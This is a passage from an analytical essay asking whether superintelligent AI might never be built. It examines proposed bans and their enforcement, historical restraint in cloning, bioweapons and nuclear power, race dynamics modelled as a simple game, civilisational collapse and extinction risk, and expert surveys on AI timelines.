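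How many people would obey a ban depends partly on the chance of getting caught. Scher cites a finding that about half of the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took fewer than eight H100s to develop. He knows of no way to find every group of chips that small. However, the value of the most important methods often becomes clear only at large scale, and experiments of that size are easier to detect. Plausibly only tens of thousands of people can do such work, so inspectors could interview many of them and governments could pay whistleblowers.

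Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem. At present a secret project needs chips and rare human experts, any of whom might reveal it. Once AI systems can do the research themselves, it will need only the chips and a copy of the right model. Inspectors would also need political backing to enter sites where they are not welcome. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory, but no member has ever used this right.

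### Technologies people have given up

Human reproductive cloning is the most complete case of restraint. After scientists in Scotland cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, dozens of countries banned the cloning of people, and the United Nations passed a non-binding declaration against it in 2005. Thirty years after Dolly, no human clone has been confirmed, although Chinese scientists cloned monkeys by a similar method in 2018. But few people want a clone, and a country that produced one would gain no advantage over its rivals. Individual scientists saw more to gain from gene-editing babies, and the taboo against that was weaker. In 2018 the researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited twins in China, and he later went to prison for the work.

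Biological weapons are a closer comparison because armies did want them. The United States gave up its programme in 1969, and more than 180 countries have since joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975 but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped to draft the convention, then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of staff. Russia admitted this only in 1992. So the treaty failed at first to restrain one of the two most powerful countries, even though the weapons were unreliable, could infect the side that used them, and added little for a country that already had nuclear missiles.

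Countries that gave up nuclear power did so openly, and some later reconsidered. Austria built a nuclear power station, voted in 1978 not to switch it on, and still has no nuclear power. Italy closed its reactors after a referendum in 1987 and voted against a return in 2011, but by 2025 its government was drafting a law to bring them back. Germany shut its last three reactors in 2023. More than 400 reactors still run elsewhere. A country without reactors can burn gas or import electricity, so giving up nuclear power had drawbacks but didn't let other countries dominate those that did it.

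These cases show that people can refuse a technology for decades, contrary to the common belief that people will build whatever they can. But none of the technologies had incentives like those for AI, which promises profits, military power and cures for diseases all at once. Enforcement is helped by the largest AI training runs needing conspicuous buildings and chips from a few factories, whereas a secret laboratory for growing anthrax needs neither. Better training methods would slowly erode that advantage.

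### Where politics stands

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. Like the draft treaty, the statement asks for a conditional delay. The prohibition could end once most scientists agreed that developers would build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and once the public strongly backed the work. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also lists Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, as a signatory. The statement's website has shown more than 71,000 signatures.

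In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence in the United States. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would punish violations with up to 20 years in prison and commit the country to seeking a worldwide ban. Its definition includes systems that merely match human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", so it would cover human-level AI too. The bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, as Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. Even if it passed, a later Congress could repeal it.

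American voters are more sympathetic than Congress, although the answers depend on the question:

- The consultancy Bryson Gillette defined superintelligent AI for 1,000 registered voters as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reports that 58% opposed companies building it and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it.
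- The Associated Press and the research centre NORC asked about the speed of AI development in general. According to Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 64% chose "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow".
- A Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 55% thought it would be good to slow AI development.
- The Future of Life Institute's own polling found 64% agreement with its statement and 5% support for the status quo, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*.

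None of these results measures support for a permanent ban. Someone can oppose companies building superintelligence now and still want it in 50 years, or want a government to build it. According to the headline of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), the network's poll found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord that includes no halt to AI development. Its main promises are independent audits, internal controls and efforts to stop AI systems from hacking into other people's computers, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026). Trump also used the occasion to back faster construction of data centres. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead,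 project optimism and police yourselves." A week earlier, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway had declared that AI must stay under human control, while Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it, according to *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026).

China's government also combines warnings with rapid development. In 2025 it proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI and adopted a plan to spread AI through most of its economy by 2030. In November 2026 its economic planning agency promised faster legislation and safety standards for AI. The same month *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. An agreement with the United States has become easier to imagine after these statements, but China has not offered to stop development.

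### Does competition defeat restraint?

Many people think a ban is hopeless because of competition. A company that stops loses its customers to one that doesn't, and a country that stops may find itself facing a rival with better weapons. Trump gives this reason for refusing to slow down, naming China as the rival. On this view it doesn't matter that most people would prefer a halt, because stopping first is too risky.

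The opposing view is that the race continues largely because people expect it to. Scher and colleagues note that Elon Musk, who has called AI a fundamental risk to civilisation, has indicated that he joined the race because he believed it would happen without him. If enough developers reason like this, they create the race they each expect. Similarly, Ken Alibek, who helped to run the Soviet biological weapons programme, later wrote that he had assumed, wrongly, that the Americans were cheating too.

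A simple game shows when each side is right. Two countries each decide whether to stop or race. Each values the outcome at 3 if both stop, 1 if both race, and 0 if it stops alone. Suppose that racing alone is worth 2, less than a joint halt, because superintelligence would be dangerous even for the winner. If *p* is the chance that the other country stops, stopping is worth 3*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so stopping is better whenever *p* is above one half. Two countries with these same interests will therefore both stop if they trust each other and both race if they don't.

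Suppose instead that racing alone is worth 4, because the winner could control its superintelligence and dominate the world. Racing is then worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 3*p* + 1, which is always more than the 3*p* from holding back. Each side would therefore do better by racing however much it trusted the other, and only inspections and penalties could prevent a race.

So the disagreement is partly about trust and partly about whether anyone could control a superintelligence. A frightening accident could turn the second game into the first, but good evidence that superintelligence is safe would reverse the change. A permanent ban would have to survive every such change of opinion, and it would become harder to defend as people learned more about controlling AI.

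### A war over chip factories

A war could stop progress without anyone deciding to stop it. China claims Taiwan, and fighting there could close the TSMC factories that make most advanced AI chips, leaving AI companies with few new chips for years.

If a war over Taiwan stopped chip production there, other countries would keep the chips they had, and researchers could go on improving methods with those. Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States also make advanced chips, Taiwan's TSMC has factories in Arizona and Japan, and the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Engineers outside Taiwan also have much of the knowledge needed to make chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the world deliberately dismantled its AI chips and the industry that makes them, a country might need a decade or more to build what superintelligence requires. A war over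 Taiwan would destroy less than that, and governments would probably want AI more afterwards, for their armies. The delay would be permanent only if the war spread until it ended industry everywhere.

### Collapse without recovery

Nuclear war is the best-studied way this could happen. Xia and colleagues (2022), in *Nature Food*, modelled how soot from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests. They estimated that more than five billion people could starve after a war between the United States and Russia. That would be the worst disaster in history, but about as many people would survive as were alive in 1960.

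Smaller populations might recover too. In a 2020 study of whether the collapse of civilisation would lead to extinction, Luisa Rodriguez considered disasters that killed up to 99.99% of people. If the deadliest of these happened today, about 800,000 people would survive. If their numbers grew 1% a year, the population would return to eight billion in a little over 900 years. At 0.1%, closer to the rate in pre-industrial farming societies, it would take about 9,200 years. Both periods are very short compared with the billion years that the Earth will probably remain habitable.

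It is harder to say whether the survivors could rebuild industry. Farming began independently in several parts of the world, which suggests that people would return to it. The Industrial Revolution happened only once, and may have needed luck. It also ran on coal that lay near the surface, much of which is gone. The astrobiologist Lewis Dartnell argued in *Out of the Ashes* (2015) that industrialising again without fossil fuels would be very difficult but might be possible. Charcoal can replace coal in making iron, as it still does in parts of Brazil, and rivers and wind can supply power. But charcoal takes a great deal of forest, which limits how much can be made.

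Survivors would have some advantages over the people who first industrialised. They would inherit crops bred for high yields, cities full of refined metal, and books on germs, electricity and engines. Even if most of the books rotted, people would know that such machines were possible. Advanced chips would come back much later than engines, because they depend on thousands of specialised suppliers. But even if making them again took 2,000 years, the collapse would only have delayed progress toward superintelligent AI.

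Civilisation could also collapse repeatedly. Suppose each industrial civilisation has a 20% chance of building superintelligence, a 70% chance of collapsing and later recovering, and a 10% chance of ending forever. Each recovery only leads to another attempt, so the chance that superintelligence eventually arrives is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.1), or about 67%. These numbers are invented, but the example shows that the outcome depends on how many collapses are permanent. Nobody has good evidence about that, because no global industrial civilisation has collapsed.

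### Extinction before superintelligence

Extinction would settle the question. Nature alone is very unlikely to cause it soon. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) reasoned from the fact that our species has survived for about 200,000 years. If the yearly chance of natural extinction were 1 in 14,000, the chance of lasting that long would be

*e*^(−200,000/14,000) ≈ 6 × 10⁻⁷,

less than one in a million. They concluded that the true rate is almost certainly lower, and probably below 1 in 87,000. The usual objection applies, that only survivors can do this calculation, but the result agrees with how long other mammal species have lasted.

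The risks people create have no such record, so the published estimates are judgements. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at one in six, counting permanent collapse and inescapable tyranny as well as extinction. He estimated each risk separately after reviewing the evidence, and warned that any of the figures could easily be wrong by a factor of three. The largest, one in ten, is for AI that people fail to control. Most of that doesn't count here, because a superintelligence that killed everyone would have arrived. The other risks, mainly engineered pandemics and dangers nobody has foreseen, add up to about 9%.

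In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together about 170 people to make forecasts, argue in teams and revise their answers. Roughly half were specialists and half were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. The median superforecaster gave a 1% chance of human extinction by 2100 and the median specialist 6%, and months of argument hardly narrowed the gap. AI accounted for 0.38 percentage points of the superforecasters' figure and about three of the specialists'. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that are settled within a few years, so it is unclear how much more to trust them than the specialists about extinction by 2100.

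Ord's figures imply that the risk of catastrophe from causes other than AI is about 0.09% a year, and the superforecasters' figures imply less than 0.01%. Both are well below the 0.2% used in earlier examples. If superintelligence had a 2% chance of arriving each year, catastrophe would come first about 4% of the time on Ord's figures and 0.4% of the time on the superforecasters'. If bans or difficult research cut the chance of arrival to 0.1% a year, those figures would rise to about 47% and 7%. So even if a ban was meant to be temporary, superintelligence might never arrive, because a catastrophe could happen while the ban was in force.

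## What surveys and forecasts say about never

Thousands of AI researchers and professional forecasters have said when they expect advanced AI to arrive, but hardly anyone has asked them whether it ever will. Most surveys ask for a year, and the headline figure is the median, with half the answers earlier and half later. A median of 2050 would stay the same even if everyone in the later half changed their answer to "never".

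### Two polls that offered "never" as an answer

In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni polled the fellows of AAAI, an international association of AI researchers. He quoted Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and asked when we would achieve it. Of the 80 fellows who replied, 25% chose "never" and 67.5% chose "more than 25 years". The other 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, and nobody chose an earlier date.

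A quarter is a large share, and this is one of the few polls about superintelligence itself. But that quarter was only 20 people, and they had no way to say how sure they were, so someone who thought "never" slightly more likely than not would have given the same answer as someone who was certain of it.

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, got more information out of the same option. In 2012 and 2013 they asked 170 people, including some of the most cited AI researchers, about a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. This is close to human-level AI. Respondents gave the years by which its arrival would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, and could tick "never" for any of the three:

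- For the 10% chance, 1.2% ticked "never". They thought human-level AI would almost certainly never arrive.
- For the 50% chance, 4.1% did. They thought "never" more likely than not.
- For the 90% chance, 16.5% did. They gave "never" a chance of more than one in ten.

Müller and Bostrom left these "never" answers out of their medians, which were 2040–2050 for a 50% chance and 2075 for a 90% chance. Including them would hardly change the first date. It would move the second later, from the year that half of the dated answers fell before to the year that 60% did.

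"Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence: A Survey of Expert Opinion" asked experts how likely it was that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within 30 years of human-level AI, assuming human-level AI was built. The median answer was 75%, which leaves a 25% chance that it would take longer or never happen.

The respondents had to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so their doubts were about whether people could build such a machine, not whether a war might interrupt the work. Both polls are also old, and most respondents had never seen a machine hold a fluent conversation when they answered.

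### The fifth that the medians leave out

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament on extinction, now regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and superforecasters. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's answers from April and May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The system must do this at no more than five times the cost of human labour. This standard is well above human-level AI but below superintelligence, which has to outperform large groups of experts.

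The median expert expected AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. But both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and both groups gave that a median chance of 80%. Multiplying the experts' dated answers by 80% gives the overall chance:

| By the end of | If AGI arrives this century | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

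The overall chance therefore doesn't reach 50% until the late 2050s. This calculation is rough because it combines the medians of two separate questions, and the result may not match any one person's view.

The remaining 20% covers arrival after 2100 as well as "never". It also covers some futures in which AGI exists, because the panelists estimated the chance that most of them would *agree* it existed. A system that a government kept secret, or that cost ten times as much as a human worker, wouldn't count. On the other hand, superintelligence is harder to achieve than AGI, so the chance of no superintelligence this century should be higher.

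In the panel's first survey, participants considered slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. The average expert answer for "rapid" was 23%, which was the share of the panel they expected to choose that scenario, not the chance that progress would be rapid. A forecaster who was certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" would have answered 23% while seeing no chance of a majority for it. The institute reworded its report after critics pointed this out in the discussion of *Introducing LEAP*. The survey also had no "none of these" option, so anyone who expected a complete stall had to answer as if one of the three scenarios would fit.

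### Every task or every occupation

AI Impacts surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to the *FAQ* on its methods. In 2023 it received answers from 2,778 people. It asked some of them when unaided machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. Both standards are close to superintelligence, although neither requires a machine to beat large groups of experts.

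| | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance | 2027 | 2037 |
| 50% chance | 2047 | 2116 |
| 50% chance, in the 2022 survey | 2060 | 2164 |

An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task could do every occupation. The 50% date for occupations should therefore be no later than the one for tasks, but it is 69 years later. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* notes that earlier surveys had the same pattern, so the gap isn't a fluke. Respondents may think of nurses and judges when they read "occupation", but of something a computer could do in an afternoon when they read "task".

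AI Impacts' survey asked researchers two questions about when machines will outdo us. Answers to one suggest that researchers expect this by 2047, and answers to the other suggest that they think it more likely than not that it won't happen this century. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends giving two points on the distribution instead of a median. Combining both questions, it puts the chance that machines will outdo us at 20% by 2048 and 80% by 2103. That leaves a one-in-five chance that they do so later or never, as in the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. The agreement is partly a coincidence, because AI Impacts told its respondents to assume that science would continue undisrupted, which excludes most bans and catastrophes.

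Some survey questions ask about the method. For a 2025 report on the future of AI research, AAAI surveyed 475 people, about two thirds of them academics, and 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Someone who expects a new method to produce AGI in 2035 would give the same answer, so this result doesn't show doubt that AGI is coming, though people sometimes quote it that way. It is also unclear what counted as a current approach. Reasoning models were only a few months old at the time, and much of the progress since has come from them.

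### Anthropic's staff and the public

In August 2026 Anthropic put mostly the same questions to 10,980 US adults and 1,334 of its own staff. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, report that 91% of the staff and 39% of the public expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff, but only 5% of US workers, think AI could handle at least four fifths of their current work by then. These questions are about specific abilities by 2030, not superintelligence, and someone who doesn't expect an ability by 2030 may well expect it in 2032.

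The two groups largely agreed about what AI can do now, so they disagree mostly about the future. Anthropic's staff may know more. They see models before the public does, and 59% of them say AI cuts the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of Americans who use AI at work. But the staff also chose to work at a company whose value depends on fast progress. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) similarly warns that surveys of AI researchers may include too many people who are optimistic about their own field.

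Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found a similar divide. Academics were more sceptical about explosive growth than researchers at the companies. Both groups accepted that recursive self-improvement is possible but disagreed about when it might happen. Twenty-five interviews can't show what the whole field thinks, but they suggest that many prominent sceptics doubt how fast AI will progress rather than where that progress will lead.

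### The OECD's scenarios for 2030

People sometimes treat the OECD's four scenarios, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also presents, as expert support for a stall. In the first, progress stalls and AI in 2030 can do little more than it could when the OECD wrote the scenarios. In the second, progress slows but AI becomes a more useful assistant. In the third, progress continues at its recent pace, and AI can complete much longer pieces of professional work. In the fourth, progress accelerates until AI matches or surpasses people in most or all cognitive abilities.

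The OECD calls all four plausible, which means the evidence did not rule any of them out, not that they are equally likely. Someone who gave the stall a 3% chance and someone who gave it 40% could both call it plausible. AI has also improved so much since then that any stall would now begin at a higher level than the OECD described.

All four scenarios end in 2030, so none of them is about whether superintelligence will ever arrive. Progress could stall in the late 2020s and superintelligence could still arrive in 2045. Progress could also stop permanently after the fourth scenario, before AI had surpassed large groups of experts.

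### How earlier forecasts turned out

The best-known early forecasts were much too optimistic. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) lists one from 1958, in which Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, a founder of MIT's AI laboratory, expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. These leading researchers were wrong by decades, though a list of failures can't show how often forecasters fail.

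Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd himself forecast that AI would score 32% on the FrontierMath test by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September.

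The biggest surprise came in mathematics, where OpenAI published an AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026. Todd reports that in AI Impacts' newest large survey, of more than 1,000 researchers in December 2024, the median date for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel was more optimistic, giving a 60% chance in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) that AI would solve or help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. If that chance was spread evenly from mid-2025 to the end of 2040, the panel gave only about a 5% chance of this happening by September 2026.

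Forecasters did better on the economy. Most of them, including Todd, expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there has been none. Some prominent predictions were too bold. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five predictions by September, and only one, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, had come true. The four failures included Elon Musk's prediction of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site picks the most prominent claims, and people who make bold claims get more attention, so its record doesn't contradict Todd's.

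### Experts who changed their minds in 2026

Many forecasters now expect AGI sooner than they did a year ago. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026* (2026) tracks individuals, because an average can move just because different people answer. During 2025, everyone it tracks except Todd moved their dates later. Everyone who changed their dates between January and April 2026 moved them earlier. Two of these people, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, pushed their dates back in 2025 after writing *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress, then brought them forward in 2026.

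By November some experts had gone further, saying that superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027 because AI is speeding up research, according to Croxton (2026) in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, a report for the news site Defense One.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel changed its forecasts less. Its members rate how much AI will matter by 2040 on a scale where credit cards score 7, electricity 8 and agriculture 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months, and the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89.

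These changes are evidence that experts respond to results and that their views are unstable. Someone who moves their forecast later one year and earlier the next is probably reacting to the latest models. That can be reasonable when forecasting the next few years, but a good year for AI is much weaker evidence about whether progress will stop permanently.

### How much opinion can settle

Forecasters earn trust by making predictions that events confirm or refute. Events could refute a prediction that superintelligent AI will never arrive, but they could never confirm it, so nobody can have a good record on such questions. As the hazard-rate examples showed, a forecaster's accuracy about the next decade is little evidence of accuracy about "never". Forecasters' recent habit of underestimating AI is therefore a good reason to expect fast progress in the next few years, but a weak reason to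 rule out a permanent stop later.

AI researchers know more than most people about training methods, but not about some other things that could determine whether progress stops permanently, such as whether a treaty could last 1,000 years or how survivors of a nuclear war would rebuild industry. When a survey's instructions are to assume that science continues undisrupted, their answers leave out those possibilities.

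AI researchers' opinions are most useful for judging whether anyone knows of a barrier to superintelligence. If asked when engineers would build a perpetual motion machine, nearly all physicists would answer "never" and cite the laws of thermodynamics. The minority of AI researchers in these surveys who doubt that superintelligence is possible have no comparable law to cite. That is fairly good evidence that nobody has found such a barrier, but much weaker evidence that none exists.

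Forecasters give a one-in-five chance that superintelligence won't arrive this century, but nobody knows how much of that chance is for "never" and how much is for the 22nd century. Researchers could make the surveys more useful by asking for the chance of superintelligence by 2100, by 2500 and ever, and then asking people who left some chance for "never" what they thought would prevent it.
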